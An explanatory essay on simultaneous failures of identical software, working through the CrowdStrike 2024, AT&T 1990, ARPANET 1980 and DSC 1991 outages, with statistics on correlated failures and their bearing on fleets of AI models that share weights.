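# Simultaneous failures of identical software, and what they show about fleets of AI systems

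## What it takes for every copy to fail at once

Many organisations run the same software on thousands or millions of machines, so a mistake in that software is in all of them. This usually does little harm, because only a few machines crash on a given day and the others carry on while someone restarts them. Occasionally one event triggers the same mistake almost everywhere, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the British magazine Prospect, and took down airline systems, broadcasters and emergency phone lines in several US states. On 15 January 1990 AT&T's long-distance telephone network, which carried over 70% of American long-distance traffic according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, broke down for about nine hours after one switch in New York paused for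 a few seconds.

People compare AI models with these cases because every copy of a model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and therefore the same flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when one model powers many applications, its faults can spread to all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about agents, AI systems that use tools over many steps to pursue a given goal, because many of them will probably run on a few similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents could fail together because of a single hostile prompt or a situation that none of them handles well.

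### Defects and triggers

A copy is one running instance of a piece of software or of an AI model, and a fleet is all the copies of the same software or model in use at a given time. A shared defect is a fault that every copy has because all of them came from the same code, data or weights. A copy fails when it stops doing its job or does it wrongly, so it can have a defect without failing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the path from defect to failure into steps. First, some input activates a dormant fault. The active fault then causes an error, meaning that part of the machine's internal state is wrong. The machine fails if the error reaches what it delivers to its users. Many errors never do, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

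A trigger is the event that turns a defect into a failure, and a latent defect is one that does no harm until its trigger arrives. A defect can stay latent for weeks or months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company released the defective code in February 2024, five months before the crash, and the code processed several configuration files without harm in between. AT&T (1990) traced its collapse to an update installed in all its switches in mid-December, about a month earlier.

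A shared defect is not enough to make every copy fail at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), which covers control systems in nuclear power plants, gives two conditions: the same fault must exist in several components, and an event must trigger it. For a common-cause failure, the trigger must also affect the components concurrently, and the IAEA counts failures as concurrent when the time between them is too short for repair or recovery. Simultaneous failure in a software fleet likewise means that many copies fail before people can step in after the first failure. Ten thousand crashes spread over a year are routine maintenance, but if the same defect causes ten thousand crashes within an hour, people have too little time to intervene.

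Definitions of common-cause failure vary. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires the failures to fall close enough together to put the success of the components' mission in doubt. It also counts components that have not failed yet but would have failed if a demand had reached them. By that rule, a fleet can have a common-cause failure while most of it still works. This suits a safety inspector, who wants to know about a defect before something triggers it. It is less useful for describing an outage, where what matters is how many copies actually failed and how quickly.

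The usual defence against failure is a spare, but a spare running the same software often fails too. Engineers who build in a second, identical component assume that hardware breaks independently, as when one pump corrodes this year and its twin some other year. Software does not corrode, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical channels give no protection against a design fault that the same input activates every time, and that guarding against one takes a separate design that does the same job. AT&T's switches had duplicate processors for the task that went wrong, and the same defect brought down the duplicates.

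Identical copies do help against what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, whose activation depends on a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. A restart or a second try usually misses that combination. Avižienis and colleagues also say that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. Big fleets probably look reliable on ordinary days because their remaining defects cause failures almost at random. The fleet-wide danger comes from a reproducible defect whose triggering input has not yet appeared in testing or use.

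Computers that share a defect fail at once only if they also receive the input that triggers it. Most Windows computers were fine on 19 July 2024. The ones that crashed ran CrowdStrike's software and had also received the new file. Computers with the same defective code that missed the file went on working. An older argument deals mostly with the shared software and says little about the trigger. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* recounts that seven security experts warned in 2003 that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They compared this to planting one crop everywhere. After the CrowdStrike outage, Prospect made the same comparison, using the Irish potato blight of the 1840s as its example, and noted that about 73% of desktop computers run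 Windows and almost 60% of Fortune 500 companies use CrowdStrike.

### Four kinds of trigger

What decides the shape of a failure, then, is how the trigger travels. In software fleets it travels in roughly four ways.

Someone can trigger a defect in every copy by sending them all a change, such as a new version, a configuration file, or a list of threats to look for. A modern vendor's distribution system can deliver the change very quickly, but the sender controls the timing and can use a staged rollout, releasing the change to successively larger parts of the fleet and checking between steps. A change can also introduce a defect that something else triggers later, and the two cases are easy to confuse. CrowdStrike's July file triggered a defect that was already there, while AT&T's December update introduced one that something else triggered in January.

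In AT&T's outage, the trigger was a message from one copy to another. When copies exchange messages, one that is failing or recovering from a fault may send a message that crashes its neighbours, which then do the same to theirs. A fault in one copy is enough to start this, and ordinary traffic keeps it going, so nobody has to send anything to the whole fleet. AT&T noted that calling volume on the day of the outage was lower than on a normal Monday.

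Dates and counters can make machines fail together even if nothing connects them. If software mishandles a particular date, it can fail everywhere at once because all the clocks reach that date together. A counter that starts when each machine is switched on is less likely to cause simultaneous failures, because the machines reach the limit at different times unless someone started them together. People can at least know the date in advance. A mild example is the leap second at the end of 30 June 2012, an extra second that timekeepers add to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. It caused some computers running Linux, a widely used operating system, to malfunction.

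The remaining kind is a local input, such as a sensor reading, which reaches only one copy. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, is the standard example. Every 737 MAX had the same design flaw, but it took effect only when an aircraft's own sensor gave a false reading. Such a defect produces a replicated failure, in which each copy fails separately from the same cause. People at least have a chance to act between failures, but that chance shrinks if the local inputs are similar, as when one storm puts ice on many sensors in the same hour.

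All four differ from a central outage, where one shared service fails and every system that depends on it stops, though nothing is wrong with those systems.

The IAEA sorts triggers a little differently, into human actions, signal trajectories (the particular sequence of inputs a system receives), external events and effects of time, and it treats failures that spread between systems separately. Any such list is provisional, even in the nuclear industry, which checks its software far more strictly than most. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015), in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called the weak understanding of this vulnerability the foremost gap in knowledge and wanted a comprehensive account of which faults and triggers matter in a nuclear plant.

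### The same average, very different days

If each of 10,000 copies in a fleet has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, the average is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failures a day. How bad that is depends almost entirely on whether the copies fail separately or together, which the average doesn't show.

Suppose first that the copies fail independently. The variance of the daily number of failures is np(1 − p), where n is the number of copies and p is the chance that any one of them fails that day. Here the variance is 9.99, so the standard deviation is about 3. Most days have between 7 and 13 failures. A day with 30 or more would come about once in four million days, or roughly eleven thousand years.

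Now suppose that all the copies fail together or not at all. Each copy still has a 0.1% chance of failing per day, and the daily average is still 10 failures. But on an average of 999 days in a thousand no copies fail, and on the remaining day all 10,000 do. The variance is now n²p(1 − p), or 99,900, which gives a standard deviation of about 316, 100 times as large as before.

The second arrangement, in which the copies fail together, looks better to its owner, at least for a while. That owner has about a 69% chance of a year without a failure, while the owner of the independent fleet would wait about sixty years for one day without a failure. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet's copies won't fail together. The owner of a single copy cannot use its failure rate to tell which kind of fleet it belongs to, because the rate is the same in both.

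The difference matters for repair. If the owner employs enough technicians to fix 20 copies a day, independent failures exceed that number on fewer than two days in a thousand, and then usually by one or two, so the technicians catch up the next morning. Joint failure exceeds it on only one day in a thousand, but leaves them with 500 days of work.

Real fleets fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always fail together), the variance becomes np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In a fleet of 10,000 machines, a correlation of just 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair, raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32.

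A larger fleet does not average the problem away either. When failures are independent, the spread shrinks relative to the average as copies are added, which is what insurers rely on. When copies fail together, the spread stays at about 32 times the average however many copies there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives the same result for a fleet of AI agents that write and deploy code, showing that adding agents does not diversify away the loss from a bad model update. That result is a theorem with illustrative numbers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured joint failures and found that two agents running on the same model both failed on 90% of the missions on which at least one of them did (2,177 of 2,418), though agents from different vendors also tended to fail on the same missions.

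### Four cases side by side

The four main cases had different triggers, as the table shows. They also differed in what a failing copy did and in who could fix it.

| Case | What the copies shared | Trigger | What a failing copy did | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Code in a security program on Windows computers | A new configuration file, sent to the fleet | Crashed the whole computer | CrowdStrike, if the computer stayed online long enough to get the corrected file; otherwise whoever could work on that computer |
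| AT&T, January 1990 | Software in the long-distance switches | Closely spaced call messages from a switch that had just recovered | Cut itself off from the signalling network for a time | AT&T's own engineers |
| Leap second, June 2012 | Timer code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | One extra second on the clock | Kept running, with very high processor load and some programs locking up | Each machine's operator, with one command |
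| MCAS, Boeing 737 MAX | The design of a flight-control function | A false reading from one sensor on that aircraft | Pushed the aircraft's nose down | Boeing, by changing the design; a crew in flight could only try to counteract it |

The leap second was the mildest of the four, partly because the affected machines stayed up and still accepted commands. The kernel developer Stultz (2012) reported in *Fix for leapsecond caused futex issue (v4)* that setting the clock to the time it already showed apparently worked around the problem. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, confirmed on its own servers that this worked without a reboot. AT&T had only 114 switches and owned all of them. Once its engineers had stabilized the network, they could carry out a rollback, returning the switches to the earlier version of the software.

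CrowdStrike had neither advantage. Its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave separate workaround steps for computers that kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file, so CrowdStrike could not fix those machines through the fast channel that had delivered the trigger.

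## A faulty update sent to every machine: CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike used that fast channel several times a day. Its main product, Falcon, protects companies' computers by running a program on each one, the Falcon sensor, which watches what other programs do and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike keeps sending the sensors descriptions of new ones. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), Falcon had worked this way from the start.

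### A security program in the kernel

The crash took down whole computers because part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which has complete control over the machine. An ordinary program, such as a web browser, runs outside the kernel, in user mode. If the browser crashes, the kernel removes it and other programs keep running. A serious error inside the kernel stops the computer, because Windows cannot restart only the failed part.

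Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies accept this risk. A security program in the kernel can see activity across the whole system, and it can load early enough during startup to catch malicious software that also tries to load early. It may handle heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, gave another reason to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Software in the kernel can inspect a new program and stop it before it does anything, while software in user mode detects the program only afterwards, which may be too late if the program does its harm quickly.

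Microsoft recommended that security software keep only a small part in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and do everything else in user mode, including reading update files. It had moved some of its own Windows code to user mode, such as the code that reads font files. But Falcon read its update files in the kernel.

### Sensor code and the files that steer it

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company changed the behaviour of its sensors. The first was to release a new version of the sensor with new code, which CrowdStrike calls Sensor Content. Each version went through automated and manual tests before it was released to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

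CrowdStrike also sent out Rapid Response Content, files of settings that tell the existing code what to look for. These files didn't get the staged rollout that new code received, and customers had no comparable choice about when to take them. Running code a version or two behind the latest therefore didn't protect a customer on 19 July, unless that version was older than 7.11, the first with the defect.

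CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) correctly stresses that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code or a kernel driver (software that extends the kernel). But the settings determined which values the kernel code would try to read, so a bad settings file could crash the computer as surely as bad code could. The distinction also affected outside testing. Microsoft's hardware laboratory programme certifies each new sensor version together with the settings files current at the time, but the file of 19 July went to sensors that had already passed certification. CrowdStrike rejects reports that it bypassed this process, and nothing suggests that it did.

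### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

The sensor's code contains what CrowdStrike calls template types, which work like blank forms. Each form has a fixed set of fields for describing one kind of activity. CrowdStrike's analysts fill in each field with the pattern that a suspicious event would match. If a field doesn't matter, they can enter a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike then sends the completed forms to the sensors in numbered files.

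Version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, added a form for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to one another. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the facts about each event supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike sent out the filled-in forms in a file numbered 291.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor did not have to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The new form passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released the first filled-in version the same day. Three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All of them worked, and none needed the 21st value.

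On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more, meant to detect named pipes that attackers had recently begun using to control compromised computers. One had a real pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to compare that pattern with a value that did not exist.

CrowdStrike later traced the crash to an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a list in memory. The sensor kept a list of 20 pointers, each holding the memory address of one of its 20 values. The new file made it fetch a 21st pointer. The code did not check the list's length, so it took whatever number came next in memory. It did check that the pointer wasn't zero, the usual sign of a missing value, but this number was not zero, so it passed. The sensor then tried to read from that address, which was not usable memory, and Windows halted the machine.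 CrowdStrike had built the sensor to recover from errors in its settings files, but ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of access to invalid kernel memory.

Microsoft examined crash reports from customers and found the failure at the same instruction, with a different stray number in the pointer. Machines therefore crashed in the same way even though the contents of their memory differed. The defect was reproducible, and a restart alone did not clear it because the file stayed on the disk and the machine read it again.

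The update contained a pattern for a 21st value, and the sensor's own code failed to supply that value. Many short accounts describe this mismatch the wrong way round. Even CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the sensor as expecting 20 fields and the update as providing 21, although the update did not provide any of the values to be compared.

### Why the validator passed the file

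CrowdStrike ran every such file through a program called the Content Validator before releasing it. The validator compared the file with the definition of the form, which gave 21 fields, so a file with patterns for 21 fields looked correct. The analysts had also filled in the form on a screen generated from that definition. Both tools therefore relied on the same wrong number, and neither compared it with the code.

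If CrowdStrike had loaded the file into a real sensor on a single Windows computer, the computer would very probably have crashed soon afterward. CrowdStrike did this kind of testing when it introduced a form, using one sample, but did not repeat it for each later file. It explained that it had relied on the March test, the validator, and the four earlier releases that had gone well. Those releases were no evidence about the 21st field, because none of them had used it.

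### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. It was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, and the first reports of trouble came from Australia, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. CrowdStrike replaced the file with a corrected version at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it.

A computer was at risk if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the sensor and was online at some point in those 78 minutes to receive the file. Apple and Linux computers don't use file 291, so they were safe. Windows computers that were switched off or disconnected for the whole interval were also safe, because they received the corrected file when they came back online. The timing probably spared many office laptops in America, where it was night, but not the servers that run around the clock.

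Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft did not explain how it reached this estimate. Crash reports alone could not have given a full count, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them, from customers who agree to send them.

The 1% figure can also mislead because it is a share of all Windows machines, most of which did not run Falcon. The defect was in Falcon, and the share of Falcon's Windows installations that crashed was necessarily higher. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by large organisations that run many critical services.

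### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the file kept other computers from crashing, but it did much less for those that had already crashed, because their sensors had to download a corrected file. The sensor loads early in startup to help it catch malicious software, so a crashed computer would restart, read the bad file from its own disk and crash again, often before it had connected to the network to get the correction.

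Some computers did get the new file in time. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart the machine first to give it a chance to download the correction before crashing, preferably over a network cable, which connects considerably faster than wi-fi. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) reported in the first week that every affected device needed manual repair, which was a slight overstatement.

If restarting failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reported that the remedy was to start it in safe mode and delete the file. Safe mode loads only essential Windows drivers, so the sensor could not crash the machine. The person making the repair then opened CrowdStrike's folder among the Windows drivers, deleted any file whose name began with "C-00000291", and restarted normally.

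This repair is simple on a single computer within reach. But many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that protects the data on a stolen machine. Repairing those computers could require a recovery key, different for each disk. CrowdStrike published instructions for finding the keys in half a dozen management systems. A company that kept its keys on a Windows server running Falcon might have had to repair that server first.

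Servers rented from a cloud provider needed another method because engineers had no physical access to start them in safe mode. An engineer could detach the server's virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Engineers could also restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09 UTC, but they would lose any later changes. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro.

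A few days later, on 22 July, CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques. The next day it added the bad file to its cloud service's list of known threats, so that Falcon would treat the file as malware. A computer that was still restarting and crashing could recover this way without anyone touching it, but again only if its network connection was good enough.

By the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. ITPro gives the first figure as the share of affected devices that were working again, but CrowdStrike's percentage covers all its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had crashed, for example, the 3% still offline would be 12% of the crashed machines, so only 88% of those machines would be working again.

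By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back within its normal week-to-week variation of about 1%. A small number of computers could still have been broken without pushing the total outside that range, and ITPro notes that some companies took weeks to recover fully. CrowdStrike stopped sending the file within 78 minutes, but its customers needed about ten days to bring the number of working sensors back to normal.

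### Security software and the kernel since 2024

CrowdStrike repaired the specific defect quickly. On 25 July it added a check on the length of the row of values, and on 27 July it began using a tool that compares the number of fields with the number of values whenever it builds a new version of the sensor. Either measure would have prevented the outage if it had been in place in February. CrowdStrike also corrected the code to supply 21 values and wrote tests that put a real pattern in every field. It began testing every new file and releasing it in stages, and gave customers some control over when and where the files arrive.

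The sensor still ran in the kernel after these changes. In August 2024 CrowdStrike argued that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver. Microsoft had already promised to reduce the need for such drivers. It met the main security companies that September, and in November it launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows harder to crash and easier to repair. In *Windows security*, Microsoft committed to new features that would let security products run in user mode, as ordinary applications do.

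The work was slow, partly because every company's product used the kernel in its own way. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Cybersecurity Dive that it meant analyzing how all these products work and then finding out whether Windows could provide the same functions differently. One worry about running security programs in user mode was speed. Another, raised by the consultant Jeff Tang, was that a security program there has the same privileges as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can attack the other.

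Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* announced in June 2025 that selected security companies would get a private preview of the Windows Endpoint Security Platform the following month. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Under this design, Windows does the delicate work in the kernel and sends notifications to the security product, which runs in user mode and can request that Windows block an action. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that the first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the part of Windows that manages access to such resources.

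As of November 2026, the industry has a way to move security software out of the kernel but has barely begun to use it. IlSoftware.it lists eight products whose makers have given dates for supporting the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to support it before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft plans to offer only a preview for its own Defender. CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protections and has not said that it will replace them entirely. Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers in general, and a mixture of security software inside and outside the kernel looks likely for years.

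IlSoftware.it observes that the platform will also make threat detection depend more on a central component that Microsoft controls. If so, a defect in that component could affect several companies' products at once, whereas the defect in file 291 affected only CrowdStrike's. But Microsoft can test one shared component more thoroughly than dozens of drivers written by other companies. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how well Microsoft does that testing.

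Microsoft has also tried to make the next repair easier with a Windows feature called Quick Machine Recovery, which detects widespread failures to start, then downloads and applies a targeted fix through Windows Update. This addresses what held up the repair in 2024, when machines crashed before they could fetch the correction. But Microsoft leaves the feature off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, which businesses mostly use. An administrator has to turn it on, and organisations that have never thought about the problem probably won't do so before they need it.

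Moving software out of the kernel does not prevent every failure of this kind either. A security program in user mode can still freeze, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule. In April 2010, McAfee, another antivirus company, sent out a wrong rule in an update to its virus descriptions, and its scanner mistook svchost.exe for a virus. Windows XP needs that file to run many of its own services. The scanner removed or quarantined it, and affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, as they did in 2024, because a computer without a network connection could not download the correction.

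The McAfee scanner correctly followed a bad instruction and did not crash, so a check like the one CrowdStrike added on 25 July would have found nothing wrong. Running the scanner in user mode would not have helped either if it could still remove files that Windows needs to run.

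## A fault passed between identical switches: AT&T, 1990

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's switches were bringing each other down with the messages they used to set up calls. AT&T therefore couldn't stop the spread by withdrawing a file, as CrowdStrike later did.

Each of AT&T's 114 long-distance switches was a 4ESS, a large computer that could handle up to 700,000 calls an hour. Voices travelled over one network, while the switches set up the calls over a separate signalling network called CCS7. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a 1995 student paper, a switch looked through 14 possible routes for a call and used the signalling network to check that the switch at the far end could accept it. If the far switch was busy, the caller got a busy signal and the line stayed free for someone else.

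Every switch also kept a status map, a record of which other switches were in service. The map was in the processor that connected the switch to the signalling network. Each switch had two of these processors, so the second could take over if the first failed.

### How one pause spread

At about 2:30 p.m., according to AT&T's technical statement, a minor hardware problem in a New York switch started its normal recovery routine. The switch stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds and signaled the switches connected to it to hold their calls. Those switches marked it as out of service. AT&T described this kind of pause as typical maintenance, which callers normally never notice.

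The December update had changed how a switch signalled that it had recovered. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, relayed an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave to the magazine Telephony. Under the old software, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, it started sending calls, and a neighbour took the first call message as the sign that it was back, which let the neighbours react more quickly.

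When that first message arrived from New York, a neighbour's processor began to update its status map. For several seconds, a software flaw allowed two call messages from New York to damage some of the processor's data if they arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other. When this happened, the processor went out of service to restart, and its duplicate took over. The duplicate ran the same software, so a second pair of closely spaced messages put it out of service too and cut the whole switch off from the signalling network.

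Like New York a few seconds earlier, the neighbour notified other switches that it was out of service, restarted and began sending them calls. Some of those calls arrived close enough together to do the same damage. AT&T had designed its switches to shut down when faulty so that they wouldn't spread trouble. Here the shutdown itself did no harm, but the return to service spread the failure. Company officials said that any of the switches could have started the failure (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

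### The misplaced break

AT&T's statement does not print the faulty code. The student paper gives a version in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, which comes down to this:

```
while messages are waiting:
    take the next message
    switch (kind of message):
        case call message:
            if the sender is marked out of service:
                if the write buffer is empty:
                    mark the sender as in service
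                else:
                    break        <-- the mistake
            process the message and set its pointers
            break
    work on the message's optional data
```

The program was in C, where a `switch` statement (unrelated to telephone switches) selects which instructions to run. A `break` inside it exits the whole `switch` statement, but the programmer apparently expected it to exit only the `if`.

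The first call message after a pause caused no trouble. The write buffer, a holding area for outgoing data, was empty, so the program marked the sender as in service and processed the message. If another message arrived before that work was finished, the buffer was not empty and the program reached the misplaced `break`. It then skipped processing the new message, when it should have left only the inner `if` and continued. The skipped steps included setting the pointers, which hold the memory addresses of the message's optional data. The program went on to work on that data without correct addresses and overwrote other data that the processor needed. Error-checking software detected the damage and shut the processor down.

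This explanation is plausible but secondhand. Within four days of the collapse, it was circulating in an unsigned message that Leonard (1990) quoted and criticised in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash* gives another version, with the `break` in the other branch of the `if`. All three accounts describe the same kind of mistake, but none of them is AT&T's own listing.

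The student paper also differs from AT&T on how the trouble began. It gives the time as 2:25 p.m., as Sims does, and says the New York switch paused because a self-test showed it was close to its load limit. AT&T blamed a hardware fault, and Seese identified the faulty part as equipment that connects the switch to its lines. The overload story may come from *Ghost in The Machine* (1990), a magazine article that the student paper lists as a reference. The article reported within two weeks of the failure that the New York computer had wrongly registered an overload. AT&T's account is the better one to follow because its engineers examined the switch. The difference doesn't affect the rest of the story, since the switch would have returned to service the same way after either kind of pause.

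### Why a month of service revealed nothing

The updated software ran through the busy Christmas season without trouble. Heavy traffic alone could not trigger the defect. A switch had to pause and come back, and then two call messages had to reach a neighbouring switch almost together during the few seconds when the neighbour was vulnerable. This took out only one of the neighbour's processors. To cut off the neighbour, a second pair of messages had to hit the duplicate processor. The defect may have knocked out single processors in December without drawing attention, because duplicates are designed to take over without human intervention.

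AT&T said that it had tested the software rigorously and that nobody could have predicted the combination of events. The TCAT note disputes this, arguing that the testers would very likely have found the mistake if they had made the program take every branch at least once and checked the results. That seems right about the faulty line, because a test can force a program down a rare path without waiting for the right traffic. But such a test would not necessarily have shown that the line could bring down a national network.

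The student paper partly blames the C language and argues that a more structured language would have made the error more obvious. Leonard thought this was nonsense, because no compiler can determine what a programmer meant, and asked instead how well AT&T had tested and reviewed the code.

### Nine hours, and how they ended

Restarting a switch cleared the damaged data but left the defect in place, so it could fail again. Ordinary calls kept generating new pairs of messages. Whether the chain reaction continued depended on how many other switches each recovery brought down.

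A calculation with invented numbers shows why the message load mattered so much. Suppose that a recovered switch sends each of the other 113 switches two call messages a second at random moments, and that each receiving switch stays vulnerable for four seconds. About eight messages arrive in that time, and each has about a 2% chance of being followed by another within a hundredth of a second, so the chance of a damaging pair is about 15%. If the duplicate processor has the same chance of being hit, the chance of losing both processors is about 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Across 113 switches, each recovery then brings down about 2.5 others on average, and the failures spread. If the traffic is halved to one message a second, the chance of a damaging pair falls to about 4% and each recovery brings down only about 0.18 others on average, so the failures die out.

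AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which had always worked before but failed this time. They did not yet understand the defect, so they had to work out what was happening from the messages passing between switches. They stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m. The student paper partly credits the lighter traffic late in the evening, and both probably helped. On Tuesday the engineers rolled back the December update, found the suspicious code and reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

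The December update was supposed to give switches faster access to those backup links. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, acknowledged that the flaw seemed to be in a feature meant to make the network more reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown*.

About half of the calls failed during those nine hours, and well over half in the first three. AT&T counted 148 million calls dialled over the whole Monday, of which 83 million (56%) were completed and 65 million were not. The student paper gives over 50 million blocked calls, and Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, about 70 million. These figures overstate how many separate conversations the collapse prevented. A normal business day brought about 80 million calls, according to Sims (1990) in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, and this was a public holiday, so many of the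 148 million were probably redials. A spokeswoman for Hilton hotels said she could get through, but it might take ten calls. Redialling probably prolonged the collapse, since each new attempt could send another message.

The chain reaction did not spread beyond AT&T's switches. The company's main rivals, MCI and US Sprint, used the same new signalling technology and reported no problems on their own networks.

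### Three updates in a circle: ARPANET, 1980

A similar failure had made the whole ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, unusable for several hours on 27 October 1980. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traces the failure to a hardware fault in one or two machines.

The ARPANET's switching computers, called IMPs, regularly sent out routing updates, which listed their working neighbours and the delay on each line. Every IMP passed new updates on to its neighbours, so an update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Each IMP numbered its updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so that new updates could be told from old ones. Because the numbers repeated, the software treated an update as newer if its number was up to 32 steps ahead of the last one.

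One IMP was losing bits from its memory, turning ones into zeros. An update numbered 44, or 101100 in binary, apparently became 40 (101000) and then 8 (001000). By the software's rule, 44 was newer than 40, and 40 was newer than 8. But 8 was also newer than 44, because the count started again after 63, which put 8 ahead by 28 steps. Each of the three updates therefore replaced another, and the IMPs kept passing them around. This used most of their processing time and memory, leaving too little to keep their lines working.

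A safety feature had probably released the bad numbers into the network. If an IMP received no sign that an update had arrived, it rebuilt the update from tables in its memory and sent it again. The network checked updates for errors in transit, but it did not check the tables each time an IMP used them, because that would have taken too much memory or processing time.

Engineers restarted several IMPs in their own building. These worked well until the engineers reconnected them and neighbouring IMPs sent them the bad updates again. Restarting every IMP at the same time would have ended the trouble immediately, but the engineers had no quick way to do it. Within an hour they found another remedy, a patch that made each IMP ignore all updates from the machine that had originally issued number 44, which was out of service anyway. Sending a patch to the whole network normally took minutes, but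 this one took hours because it had to travel over the network it was supposed to repair.

Unlike AT&T's code, the routing program did what its designers intended, but all the IMPs shared a flawed rule for deciding which update was newer. The engineers corrected the rule by no longer counting a number exactly 32 steps ahead as newer, which breaks the circle between 8 and 40. Rosen thought this fix was too narrow. He wanted an alarm that would detect when any process was using too much of an IMP's capacity and put the machine into a state from which engineers could restart it remotely.

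### Distress signals: the DSC outages, 1991

In June and July 1991, local telephone service failed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and the Washington region. On 26 June alone, about 5 million Bell Atlantic customers lost service for eight hours and 3 million Pacific Bell customers for three, according to the Deseret News article *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991). The two companies ran separate networks on opposite coasts, but both used signal transfer points (computers that direct signalling messages) made by DSC Communications of Texas.

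DSC had sent out a patch in which one of its best programmers had typed a 6 instead of a D. A Washington Post article reprinted in Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software* reports that a company executive told Congress the flaw was three wrong bits. These are probably the same mistake, because in hexadecimal, which programmers often use for patches, D stands for the bits 1101 and 6 for 0110, which differ in three places. DSC had skipped its usual four months of testing because the change was so small.

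A signal transfer point that was having trouble was supposed to warn the others so that they could route calls around it. With the faulty patch, these warnings flooded the network and crowded out the messages that set up calls. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch Causing Phone Outages Fixed, Experts Say* (1991) described DSC's first remedy, new instructions that worked like a circuit breaker, stopping one machine's warnings from congesting the whole network. This remedy did not depend on finding the typing error.

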